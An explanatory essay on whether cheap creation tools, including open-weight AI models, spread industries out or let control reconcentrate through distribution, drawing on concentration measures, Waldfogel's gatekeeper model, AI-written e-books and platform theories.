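# Do cheap creation tools decentralize industries for long, or do they reconcentrate?

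## What it means for an industry to spread out or concentrate

A creation tool is a technology that lowers the cost or the skill needed to make a product. Since the 1970s, tools such as home recording equipment, page-layout software, game engines and the web have let one person or a small team do work that once needed a firm. Each drew many new producers into its industry. Accounts differ on whether sales, attention and profit then spread out too, or whether a few stores, platforms and toolmakers ended up with most of them. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or works hold most of the sales, attention or profit. An industry has reconcentrated when concentration rises after a cheap tool has let many newcomers in, even if it rises at a different stage of the business from the one the tool opened up.

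These older cases matter for forecasting the course of AI. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, while other developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organizations by early August 2026, argues that downloadable models create competition and so keep the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. As a precedent, it cites open-source software, which it says began as a challenge to tight corporate control of code and now supports most of the internet. Many of the signatories, including Amazon and Nvidia, have a financial interest in this argument because they sell the computing on which downloaded models run. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws a different lesson from much the same history. Microsoft and Apple consolidated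 the personal computer industry, Google and a few others came to dominate the internet, and Android and iOS divided the phone market, though open source survived as a counterweight.

The two accounts are compatible. Free software can run the internet's servers while one company handles most web searches. Much of the disagreement about whether cheap tools decentralize an industry arises because people are looking at different parts of it.

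### Four layers

Four layers, or stages between maker and user, matter here: tools, production, distribution and attention. For a novel sold as an e-book, the tools layer includes the word processor and any AI model used to draft chapters. The author and the publishing house, if there is one, belong to production. Amazon's store, including its search results and recommendations, belongs to distribution. Attention consists of the time readers have and the books they spend it on. No firm owns attention, though many compete to steer it, and concentration in that layer depends on how many different works or authors the audience chooses.

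A cheap creation tool directly affects production, but it doesn't give audiences more time. *Dream machine* (2026) gives the example of the music service Deezer, which in 2026 receives 75,000 AI-made tracks a day from its suppliers, while a listener has the same number of waking hours as in 2016. Any effect on distribution or attention is therefore indirect and could go either way. The increase in new works might make buyers less dependent on a few suppliers, or more dependent on whoever sorts the works.

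A gatekeeper is a firm that decides which works get made or reach the public, such as a record label or a publisher. A chokepoint is a stage that most sellers must pass through to reach buyers, which lets its owner set terms. A store can be a chokepoint without being a gatekeeper. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's self-publishing service as one where listing a book costs almost nothing and requires no editor's approval. Yet most self-published American books come out through that service, so an author who no longer needs a publisher's permission may still have little choice about where to sell.

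### What the measures show and what they miss

In *Long Tails vs. Superstars* (2010), Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith complained that researchers lacked consistent metrics for two effects appearing together in online sales, a growing variety of obscure products and a growing dominance of hits. Researchers still lack consistent metrics. They commonly use four measures, and each can mislead.

The simplest measure is the number of entrants, meaning new producers or new works. It shows whether a tool has opened up production, but it doesn't measure income. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled books with any sales that quarter was 19.2 times its level three years earlier. Quarterly revenue was only 8.9 times its earlier level, so revenue per selling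 book had fallen by more than half.

Those multiples need careful interpretation because the sample holds only books published since 2023. It starts from almost nothing and ages as it grows, and books usually sell less after their launch. The researchers therefore also compared books over the same period, from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Revenue per selling book still fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Counting bylines can also overstate the number of producers. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names, which would count as 21 entrants.

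Top share is the part of all sales or attention that goes to the leading works or firms. Here the trouble lies in the word "leading". Tan and Netessine (2013), in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened*, used 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave between 2000 and 2005 as a stand-in for demand. The ten most popular titles lost share over the period. The most popular 1% of titles gained it, and the top 20% went from 86% of demand to 90%. Both results come from the same data. The number of films with ratings had grown about fourfold, so the top 1% contained about four times as many films at the end as at the start, while the top ten still contained ten. Anyone who quotes a top share has to say whether it is a fixed number of works or a percentage, and a percentage of what. (Tan and Netessine left out films that nobody was rating, which by 2005 outnumbered the rated ones two to one.)

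The top firms' combined share can also hold steady while the firms themselves change. It therefore doesn't show whether the same firms stay on top for ten years or new ones replace them every season, which makes a great difference to a newcomer's prospects.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market, which gives large firms extra weight. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a page of guidance for merger cases, gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market of many small firms scores near 0 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is more intuitive. For 2,600, it is a little under four.

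American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. This threshold is a policy choice that can change, and the 2010 merger guidelines set it at 2,500 (Macheel, 2024). Macheel is more concerned that the score depends on how the market is defined. Apple's position among all mobile phones, for example, is very different from its position among expensive smartphones. The index also leaves out profit margins and firms that might enter the market. It can also be slow to reflect concentration on digital platforms, where buyers and sellers attract each other until one firm has nearly the whole market.

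Share of profit, meaning how much of an industry's profit goes to each layer or firm, comes closest to what most people mean when they ask who won. It is also the hardest measure to find, because private firms seldom publish their profits and a company that works in several layers can run one at a loss to help another. Even good sales data may not show it. The revenue in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is what readers paid, before Amazon deducted its take rate (the percentage of each sale that a store or platform keeps) and before writers covered their costs.

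### A worked example

Suppose four publishers of equal size make all the books in a country and sell them through ten retailers of equal size. Then a cheap tool for making books becomes available. Some years later, 1,000 creators of equal size make the books, and two online stores sell them, one with 75% of sales and the other with 25%.

| Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 4 × 25² = **2,500** | 1,000 × 0.1² = **10** |
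| Distribution | 10 × 10² = **1,000** | 75² + 25² = **6,250** |

Production in the industry decentralized, from four equal producers to a thousand, while distribution concentrated, from the equivalent of ten equal shops to the equivalent of 1.6. A researcher who studies production and one who studies distribution will therefore report opposite trends, and both will be right. An average of the two scores would not describe either stage.

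The HHI does not measure how revenue is split between the people who make the work and those who sell it. Suppose that in the same example readers spend $100 million a year both before and after the tool arrives, and sellers keep 30%. Before the tool, each publisher receives $17.5 million and each retailer $3 million. Afterwards, each creator receives $70,000, the smaller store $7.5 million and the larger store $22.5 million. Distributors still receive $30 million in total, but the largest recipient is now a store instead of a publisher. If the larger store then raises its take rate to 40% and sales stay the same, another $7.5 million moves from creators to the store, and neither HHI changes.

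Treating the creators as equal is a simplification. If ten of the thousand instead become stars with 5% of sales each, and the other 990 share the remaining half, the top 1% of creators hold 50% of the market. Yet the HHI for production rises only from 10 to about 253, still too low to concern any competition authority. In markets with thousands of makers and a few hits, top share captures inequality that the HHI barely reflects.

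### Four older industries and AI

The older evidence comes mainly from four cases. Home recording, first on cassette machines and later on computers, let musicians make records without renting a studio. Desktop publishing let one person lay out pages that had needed a typesetter, and e-books later eliminated printing costs. Game engines provide reusable software for graphics, physics and other common functions, so a small team can build a game without writing all of that itself. Web publishing let anyone with an internet connection publish a page without a printing press or a broadcasting license.

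An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training code and data. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

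The terms "open" and "closed" describe individual models better than companies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a strategic choice that a firm can revise. Meta distributed the weights of its Llama models but did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it introduced that model in April 2026. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed and has released smaller open-weight ones. Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers when it runs the models for them.

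The same paper separates developers, who train models, from deployers, who adapt them into products for end users. An open-weight model is therefore a cheap creation tool for deployers and a rival product for labs that sell access to closed models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026. This figure has the same limits as other counts of entrants, and Xu and colleagues note that it does not measure shares of the market for applications.

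### Three views and where they part

One view is that cheap creation tools spread an industry out for good. The cost and skill required to make things used to keep people out, and the tools removed that barrier. Because nobody can take the tools back, on this view, both production and success stay more widely shared than before. The open-weights letter applies this reasoning to AI.

A rival view holds that control reconcentrates through distribution. A thousand creators need a way to reach buyers just as four publishers did, but each has less bargaining power. The platforms that *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* lists fit this pattern, although a list of winning platforms doesn't show what happened to the people who sold through them.

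On the third view, an industry would concentrate even without a chokepoint. Tan and Netessine trace half of this view to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who argued in 1981 that small differences in talent become large differences in earnings because audiences do not accept a slightly worse performer as a substitute and one performance can serve many people. The other half is that when a tool makes an adequate product cheap, leading firms may spend more to stand out. Economists call this spending, which grows with the market, an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because firms cannot recover it, and endogenous because they choose to raise it to beat rivals on quality.

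All three could hold at once in different layers, so part of the disagreement is about which layer counts. Someone who cares about who gets to publish will look at production, while an investor will look at profit. In AI, the market itself is also hard to define. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automated tasks and that closed ones will dominate as direct assistants to office workers. Whether that counts as spreading out depends on whether these uses are treated as one market or two.

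The speed of reconcentration also matters, because if control takes twenty years to return, a five-year forecast can treat the spread as permanent. The Interconnects essay has a much shorter timeline. It predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with effects on their models' capabilities three to nine months later.

Another question is whether regulation, a rival store or an open standard can undo reconcentration once it has happened. AI is an unusual case because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Today's open models will therefore remain available whatever happens to the firms that made them, but new ones will exist only if someone pays to train them.

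The last disagreement is over whether AI is enough like earlier tools for their history to be a guide. A musician could keep making records with an old tape machine, but a company that builds on a downloaded model may find that its competitors have rented a better one. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

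## The view that cheap tools spread production and success for good

Optimists about cheap tools argue that when a film, a record or a book costs a lot to make and sell, someone has to decide in advance which ones to fund, and that person is often wrong. Cheap tools let creators go ahead without asking permission. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler applied this kind of reasoning to work done outside firms, the journalist Chris Anderson to shops, and the economist Joel Waldfogel to the studios, labels and publishers that choose what gets made. Waldfogel's version has the most data behind it.

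### Production outside firms

Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) argues that for most of the twentieth century, reaching a large audience required a printing plant or a transmitter, so the people who made information and culture mostly worked for organizations that could afford one. Once ordinary people owned networked computers, they could write software or encyclopedia articles without having to sell them, because they enjoyed the work, needed the result or wanted recognition.

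An earlier article by Benkler, *Coase's Penguin* (2002), explains how thousands of strangers can finish a project without a boss or a price to direct them. The work has to divide into pieces that people can do separately, many of them small enough for someone with a free hour. Combining the pieces and throwing out bad ones has to take little effort. Benkler thought volunteers then had an advantage over firms, because people usually know better than a manager what they are good at. Linux and Wikipedia fit these conditions well, but a novel is much harder to divide.

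Sales data leave out almost all of this kind of production, since a free encyclopedia has no share of encyclopedia revenue however many people read it. But Benkler did not think the future of such production was secure. Much of the book concerns fights over copyright and network rules that could return control to the older industries, so "for good" is a stronger claim than Benkler made.

### The long tail

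Anderson's *The Long Tail* (2006) argues that a shop stocks only what sells fast enough to cover the cost of its shelf space, while an online store can list nearly everything. The slow sellers, which form the long tail of the sales curve, can add up to a large market.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith estimated in 2003 that being able to buy any book on Amazon, rather than only the 100,000 most popular titles, was worth $1.03 billion to Americans in 2000. That sum is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. The estimate may be too high. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, cite an objection by Quan and Williams that local shops choose stock to suit local tastes, so their customers miss less than a national ranking implies.

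Anderson also made a claim about concentration, that the tail was gaining importance relative to the hits. Tan and Netessine showed with Netflix data that whether this is true can depend on how one defines the hits. The consumer benefit that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated doesn't depend on whether Anderson was right about concentration.

Neither argument requires a new creation tool. The slow-selling books already existed, and the internet made them easier to buy.

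### Waldfogel's model

Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, considers works that would never have existed at the old cost. Suppose a project would earn an amount y if someone made it. A gatekeeper, such as a studio executive, cannot see y in advance and has only a guess:

y′ = y + ε

The error ε can be positive or negative. Making and releasing the work costs T, so the gatekeeper funds it only if the guess y′ is greater than T. When a cheap tool lowers the cost to T′, projects with guesses between T′ and T can also go ahead.

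How much these extra projects are worth depends on how much gatekeepers err in choosing what to fund. If they never erred, every added project would earn less than the weakest one they had funded before. If they often err, some of the added projects would have paid off even at the old cost.

Suppose each of 100 projects has a 5% chance of earning $60,000 and otherwise earns about $3,200, so its expected revenue is about $6,000. The gatekeeper cannot tell in advance which will be hits. When T is $10,000, the gatekeeper refuses all 100. When T falls to $5,000, all 100 go ahead and about five become hits. Together the projects earn about $600,000 and cost $500,000, although about 95 of them lose money. This failure rate is realistic, since Waldfogel cites estimates that only 5 to 10% of new creative products earn back their costs.

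A gatekeeper with perfect foresight would have funded the five hits at the old cost. The fall in T would then have added nothing, because the other 95 projects earn less than 5. In this example, the cheap tool helps only because the gatekeeper cannot recognize a hit in advance.

The example also shows that the spread of success can be limited, since five of the 100 projects take half the revenue. The model predicts that hits will come from people whom gatekeepers would have refused, but it gives no reason to expect the money to be divided more equally.

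### How large the gain is

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the value of these unexpected hits in recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. They used a demand model to convert each song's market share into a score for its appeal, based on 2011 digital sales in 17 countries. For songs released in the United States that year, they forecast the score from facts known before release, such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label. The forecast explained about 32% of the variation in the actual scores.

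They next estimated what American listeners would have lost if two-thirds of that year's new songs, about 90,000, had never come out. Without the songs that sold worst, which is the ordinary long-tail calculation, listeners would have lost $0.51 million. Without the songs forecast to sell worst, they would have lost $10.09 million, because some of those songs became popular. The second loss is 19.8 times the first, hence the claim that the gain from new production is about 20 times the ordinary long-tail gain. When the researchers also counted sellers' revenue and the cost of making the songs, the ratio was 11.6.

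The ratio depends heavily on how well record companies can predict success, but it barely changes with assumptions about how readily listeners swap one song for another. A company that has heard the song probably predicts better than researchers who know only its label and the artist's history. When Aguiar and Waldfogel simulated a forecast that explained 43% of the variation, the ratio fell to 7.6. Another version, fitted to the 2011 releases, gave a ratio of 13.

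The gain is also small relative to the market, even though it is twenty times that from the ordinary long tail. It was $10 million in a market with $7 billion of sales, and counting the extra songs released in every year since 2000 raises it only to about $43 million. The ordinary long tail in music is worth little because songs outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5% of sales, compared with about 40% for books.

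In *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, Waldfogel (2022) made a simpler version of the comparison for other industries, using shares of sales or audience interest.

| Industry | Variation in success that the forecast explained | Gain compared with the ordinary long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 19.8 times |
| Television | 11% | 12.9 times |
| Books | 22% | 8.6 times |
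| Film | 57% | 3.8 times |

Film turned out to be the most predictable of the four, even though economists often support the model by quoting the screenwriter William Goldman's line about Hollywood, "nobody knows anything". The data behind the last three rows are rough, because Waldfogel measured interest in films and television shows by how many IMDb users had rated them, and the book data cover only titles that reached a weekly top 150.

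### Outsiders among the winners

If the model is right, works that the old gatekeepers would have passed over should make up a growing share of the hits. Film is a good test because equipment prices fell so far. From about 2005, a digital camera good enough for a professional-looking film cost a few thousand dollars, roughly 1% of the price of earlier equipment. American feature production rose from about 500 films in 1990 to nearly 3,000 in 2010. The number scoring 87 or more on the review site Rotten Tomatoes rose from fewer than 40 in 1993 to 100 in 2012.

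Waldfogel's 2017 article reports that independent films' share of box-office and DVD revenue grew from 20% in 2000 to about 40% in 2012. In television, shows from outside the major broadcast networks and HBO made up under 10% of the most highly rated series in 1970 and about 75% by 2010. Independent record labels and self-published authors also made gains on the bestseller lists.

The article's text describes the film figure as revenue, but its chart labels the DVD series "listings", which suggests a count of titles. "Independent" is also a broad category that can include both a crew with one cheap camera and a company like Lionsgate, which released *The Hunger Games* in 2012. Waldfogel later gave a lower estimate of what cheap production added. He assumed that the industry would have made the 250 most promising films of 2016 anyway, and attributed about 10% of film revenue to all the others.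 By that estimate, much of the independents' 40% went to films that would have existed without the new tools.

The television figure measures viewers' ratings, not who earned the money. Cheap cameras were also only part of the cause. Until about 1990, the three national networks had room for around 25 new series a year, and then cable and later the internet added room for far more. Producers could take a rejected script to more outlets, but most of those outlets still had someone who decided what to buy. Television is therefore better evidence that more gatekeepers find more hits than that creators no longer need gatekeepers.

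### AI-written books and worse odds

Cheaper cameras and recording software mainly let more people try. A language model also changes what they produce, so it may change the chance of a hit as well as the cost. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) studies this in Amazon's e-book store, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. AI-detection software, run on over 50,000 randomly chosen titles, flagged AI text in almost none of those released through 2022 and in more than 60% of those released in 2025.

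Books with detected AI text had far fewer reader ratings, which the researchers use as a measure of readership. With the AI books included, the new releases of 2025 gave readers about 7% more consumer surplus than the human-written releases alone would have, a modest gain for a tripling of output. In the worked example, this would be like a tool raising the number of projects from 100 to 300 but cutting the chance of a hit from 5% to 2%, so expected hits rose only from five to six.

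An earlier version of the study, from January 2026, estimated the long-run gain at a quarter to a half. In it, Reimers and Waldfogel compared a hypothetical world in which every existing book came from the pre-AI process with one in which every book came from the newer process. The later estimate is a better guide to what AI added because it compares actual books with and without detected AI text. In the January version, the 100 most popular releases in each category and month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked releases were more popular, which fits the idea of more attempts at worse odds.

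AI books may become more likely to find readers. The gap in readership between AI and human books narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025. Much of the gap reflects who uses AI, since inexperienced and less successful authors took it up more often. Among books by the same author, the gap is only a little over a third as large.

Whether the newcomers hurt existing authors depends on whether harm is measured by output or by sales. The newest version of the study, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), reports that previously active authors released more books in the AI period and kept up their output of books without AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had sales records, found that books with AI text won a growing share of sales and took top-ranked places from books without it.

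### Who kept the gains

Creators may not earn a good living even if outsiders have more hits and audiences benefit. Waldfogel's 2022 study used American tax records to follow self-employed people in creative industries. Their number roughly doubled between 1997 and 2016, to about a million. Their combined earnings rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion, but average earnings fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 after inflation. In separate survey data, earnings held steady at the middle and top and fell at the bottom. Waldfogel suggests that an influx of new workers explains the decline, in which case established creators did not necessarily become poorer. The figures don't measure how much money the stores and platforms kept.

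Large companies can also benefit from outsiders' success. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his 2018 book *Digital Renaissance*, Waldfogel said that the major record labels had cut their rosters and concentrated on predictable artists. He said riskier artists developed on their own or with independent labels, and that it made sense for them to move to a major once they had proved there was a market for their work. In the worked example, the 95 failures lose a total of about 175 and the five hits make a profit of 275. A label that signs the five after they succeed shares in their later earnings and bears none of the failures' losses.

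The claim that the spread is permanent has less support than the claim that it happened. Cameras stay cheap, but T in the model also includes the cost of getting noticed, which could rise as more works compete. Waldfogel answers that testing a song now takes fewer listens. A radio station with 100,000 listeners uses a million listens when it plays a song ten times, while a streaming service can learn whether people like the song from far fewer. He acknowledges that early popularity can feed on itself, so that a song with a lucky start pulls ahead of better ones.

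The data also stop early, with the film shares ending in 2012, the television shares in 2010 and the song sales in 2011. Spotify had half a million paying subscribers in 2010 and 50 million by March 2017, so most of this evidence describes a market in which people still bought discs and downloads. In the Wharton interview, Waldfogel said that many film and television producers feared Netflix would become a bottleneck they all had to go through.

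## The view that control returns through distribution

On the view that control returns through distribution, most creators end up in the same position as the film and television producers who worried about Netflix. Those producers could buy a good camera for a few thousand dollars, but they still needed someone to bring them viewers.

On this view, creation tools bring in so many new works that buyers have trouble finding good ones. A service that makes searching easy attracts buyers, sellers follow them, and the wider choice attracts still more buyers. Once sellers depend on the service, its owner can take a larger share of each sale, charge for prominent placement or change how it ranks works. No single writer has explained every step equally well, so the strongest case combines several theories.

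### Where profit goes when a product becomes cheap

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that profit goes to whoever solves the problem that still limits a product. He made the argument at an open-source software conference in 2004, in a talk that Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces. Early computers were not good enough for their users, and improving them required one company to design all the parts together. IBM did this and had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit. Once computers were good enough for most people, manufacturers could assemble them from standard parts. A rival could match any improvement by buying the same parts, so the assemblers lost their pricing power. The profit moved to Microsoft and Intel, whose operating system and chips still limited what a computer could do.

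Christensen expected free software to have a similar effect. Linux was turning the operating system into a commodity, so the money would be in whatever people built on top of it, such as Google's search engine.

In the talk, Christensen called this the law of conservation of modularity. Every's *Finding Power* explains that this is the same idea as the "law of conservation of attractive profits". Christensen and Raynor's *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) formally states that when attractive profits disappear at one stage, an opportunity to earn them usually emerges at another. This claim is much weaker than a conservation law in physics, because total profit can rise or fall.

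If cheap tools make novels plentiful, someone else involved in producing or selling them should start to earn more. This could be a retailer, but it could also be an editor or a publicist. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, the economist David Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily rivals can copy it and how scarce its "complementary assets" are. These are the other things a company needs in order to sell the invention, such as factories, sales staff and repair services.

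Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use such a complex machine. EMI was not equipped to provide them, but General Electric and Technicare were, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and soon left the business.

A company that designs running shoes has less to fear, because many factories can make them. The danger comes from a bottleneck, an asset that everyone needs and few can supply. Teece thought distribution often became one. Cheap creation tools make this more likely, since a tool that anyone can buy gives nobody an advantage. Copyright gives creators some protection, because a rival cannot legally sell someone else's hit song, whereas General Electric could study EMI's scanner and build its own. Teece's reasoning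 therefore implies that a store will have more power over writers of interchangeable thrillers than over the owner of a hit.

### How one store gathers buyers and sellers

Ben Thompson argued in *Aggregation Theory* (2015), published in his business newsletter Stratechery, that the internet changed which asset is scarce. Newspapers, book publishers and broadcasters used to have power over writers and producers because they controlled the means of reaching an audience. The internet made it almost free to deliver a digital product and to deal with each customer directly. Distributors then had to compete on how well they served users, and the winner could treat its suppliers as interchangeable.

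Thompson calls the winner an aggregator. Under a later definition, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an aggregator must have a direct relationship with users, serve each additional user at no extra cost, and have a network that makes new users cheaper to acquire as it grows. A critic quoted in Stratechery described the theory as two-sided market theory with some feedback loops.

A market is two-sided when a service has to attract two groups that want to reach each other, such as readers and authors. It has two-sided network effects when more readers make the service more valuable to authors and more authors make it more valuable to readers. Suppose one bookstore has 900,000 customers and a rival has 100,000, and each customer spends an average of one cent a year on a particular author's books. The larger store takes a 30% fee, so the author receives $6,300 a year from it. The author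 would receive only $1,000 from the rival, even if it charged no fee.

However, if listing a book in a second store takes little effort, most authors will use both stores, and the rival will have most of the same books as the leader. Network effects protect the leader much better when selling in two stores is difficult or a contract forbids it.

Even a rival with the same books has to overcome switching costs, which are whatever customers would lose by moving. Doctorow and Giblin, in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, describe how Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, encrypts the books it sells so that only approved software can play them. A listener who switches to a competitor must give up those books or keep two libraries. Amazon says the encryption prevents piracy. Doctorow and Giblin answer that tools for removing it are freely available, so its main effect is to keep customers from leaving.

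They call the result an hourglass market, with many creators at one end, a large audience at the other and a few companies in the narrow middle. Economists call a market with only one big buyer a monopsony. Doctorow and Giblin also apply the term to platforms, because an author with one practical route to readers has much the same problem as a worker with one possible employer.

### How a store gains while sellers compete

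Suppose ten game makers together sell $10 million of games a year through one store, which keeps 30%. Each maker spends $200,000 a year on development. A new tool then lets anyone make comparable games for $7,000 a year, and newcomers keep entering until profits fall to zero. For simplicity, total sales stay the same, every maker sells an equal amount, and the store has no running costs.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
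|---|---|---|
| Game makers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total sales | $10 million | $10 million |
| Store's 30% | $3 million | $3 million |
| Makers' costs | $2 million | $7 million |
| Makers' profit | $5 million | $0 |

Competition among the makers does not change the take rate. The store earns the same amount as before, but its share of the combined profit has risen from 37.5% to 100%. The makers' $5 million went to the newcomers' development costs, not to the store.

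The store earns more from new works only if they increase total spending. If the wider choice leads customers to spend $12 million, the store's fee brings in $3.6 million, and another 200 makers can enter before profits disappear again. If competition instead drives prices down and sales fall to $8 million, the store's income drops to $2.4 million.

Entry also weakens each maker's bargaining power with the store. When there were ten makers, each brought the store $300,000 a year in fees and could threaten to leave. Now each brings in $3,000, and if one left, most of its customers would probably buy something else from the same store. If the store raises its take rate to 40% and sales hold up, its income rises to $4 million. Makers drop out until about 857 remain, and few customers notice.

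In practice, a few games would be hits, and their makers could still bargain with the platform owner. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, describes how platform owners limit this danger by encouraging competition among their suppliers, so that no supplier of a popular game or program becomes a bottleneck. Welcoming new sellers therefore helps them while weakening the bargaining position of every existing seller.

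### How terms get worse

A store can make its terms worse for sellers without changing its published take rate. Audible let subscribers return audiobooks months after downloading them, even if they had listened to the end, and it took back the author's royalty each time. The policy gave customers a reason to keep subscribing. Audible reported only net sales, so authors couldn't see the returns until October 2020, when an error put three weeks of them into a single day's figures. Some authors found that returns had canceled hundreds or thousands of sales.

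Doctorow and Giblin are campaigning against such practices, and one case cannot show how common they are. But the case does show that researchers who track only headline fees can miss a large cost. Authors also had some power to resist, since a campaign led by the Australian writer Susan May forced Audible to change some of its practices.

Changes in ranking are harder to judge. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that 70% of the videos people watch on YouTube come from its recommendations. When the system rewarded clicks, some creators used suggestive preview images to draw viewers to unrelated videos. YouTube then gave more weight to viewing time, and the trick mostly stopped working. Those creators lost income because of the platform's decision, but viewers got what they had wanted to watch.

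In 2017, brands boycotted YouTube because their advertisements had appeared beside hateful videos. YouTube then made it much harder for creators to earn advertising money. This case fits the view better, since many creators who had nothing to do with the hateful videos lost income and could do little about it. But YouTube was responding to pressure from advertisers, who can also have power over a platform.

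TikTok's design affects bargaining more directly. It shows each new video to a small group and then to more people if that group responds well, so a beginner can reach a large audience without followers. The essay suggests that this also makes it easy for TikTok to replace an established creator.

The volunteers Benkler described could leave a website without losing income. Tang (2026) argues in *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* that this account of online creativity is out of date. Since YouTube and other platforms began sharing revenue, many people have started earning a living from what they post. Tang compares them to Uber drivers, who also depend on a company's algorithm for work.

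### Wu's cycle

The legal scholar Tim Wu made the broadest historical claim for this view in *The Master Switch* (2010), arguing that telephones, radio, film and computing followed a pattern he called the Cycle. A new technology is at first open to hobbyists and small firms. Customers then tire of uneven quality, established companies feel threatened, and a powerful businessman takes control, often with the government's help. The industry stays closed until another invention opens it again. Wu acknowledged that closing an industry often brought better and more reliable service.

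Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* (2011), compared Wu's book with the historical record and concluded that he had found only one of many possible cycles. After the first Bell telephone patents expired in 1894, independent companies built their own networks, and by 1907 they had more than half of American telephones. Wu blamed their decline on Bell buying them out with the backing of the banker J.P. Morgan. But the independents still had 45% of the market in 1913, and Bell's purchases fell sharply after it made an agreement with the government that year, known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Many of the independents also hoped to become the new monopoly themselves rather than keep the industry open.

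Other theories predict nearly the reverse of Wu's pattern. Christensen argues that one company makes everything in a young industry, and specialists take over the parts as it matures. Decherney and colleagues give cable television as an example. In 1990, cable operators had ownership ties to half of all cable networks and to 13 of the 15 most watched. By 2009, they had ties to 6% of networks and to 2 of the top 15.

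These figures are good evidence against the idea that industries always become more integrated. They are weaker evidence against the distribution view, because a cable company can sell its channels and still be the only one serving a town. Wu's history is likewise limited support for the view. It shows that open industries have closed, but patents, buyouts and regulation helped close them, along with control of access to customers. One reviewer of *The Master Switch* objects that Wu gives too much weight to powerful men and too little to market forces and economies of scale.

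### Objections and replies

Platforms create markets as well as control them. An author who keeps 70% of a sale that would never have happened without the platform is better off. Someone also has to start a two-sided market when there are no buyers because there are no sellers. Decherney and colleagues note that Apple's subsidiary Claris produced early software for the Macintosh, and that cable operators paid for the first generation of cable programs because too few independent producers came forward.

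Wu accepts much of this. In a review of *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, Kim (2026) summarizes Wu's 2025 book as saying that successful platforms first match buyers with sellers, build trust, help small businesses and encourage innovation. Later they buy rivals and squeeze the people who depend on them, a stage Wu calls extraction. In an interview with Cox (2025), *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, Wu defined extraction as the power to get more from people than they would pay in a competitive market. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the competitive price when one store has most of the customers. A fee that rises without any improvement in the service is probably the best available sign.

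Lyall Taylor, a blogger whose criticisms Thompson answered in Stratechery's *The Problem with "Aggregation Theory"*, doubted that platforms would keep their position, because high profits attract competitors and badly paid suppliers have a reason to merge. Taylor's example was music, where three companies controlled almost all commercial recordings while several streaming services competed to offer them. The record companies were very profitable, but the streaming services were not yet making money.

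Thompson conceded that the original theory had paid too little attention to whether suppliers were fragmented. This matters because a cheap tool adds thousands of small suppliers but doesn't break up the large ones or their catalogs of old hits. Thompson also agreed that any company can be overtaken by competitors, but said this didn't show that platforms lacked power in the meantime.

Doctorow and Giblin go further and argue that locked-in customers keep rivals out. Their argument is convincing for audiobooks, where listeners have libraries to lose, but less so for a free search engine, since trying another takes seconds. Even a successful rival might not help sellers much, because if it took most of the old store's customers, sellers would depend on it just as heavily.

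The most damaging objection is that the theory can explain any outcome if its supporters choose the layer afterwards. Some part of every industry makes money, so someone can always say that control moved there. In 1986, for example, personal computer manufacturers were struggling to get shelf space in computer shops, so an industry insider, quoted by Teece, said that "the point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". Christensen, looking back at the same industry, placed the profit in chips and operating systems. Even at the 2004 conference, the publisher Tim O'Reilly disagreed with Christensen about which layer the Linux company Red Hat belonged to.

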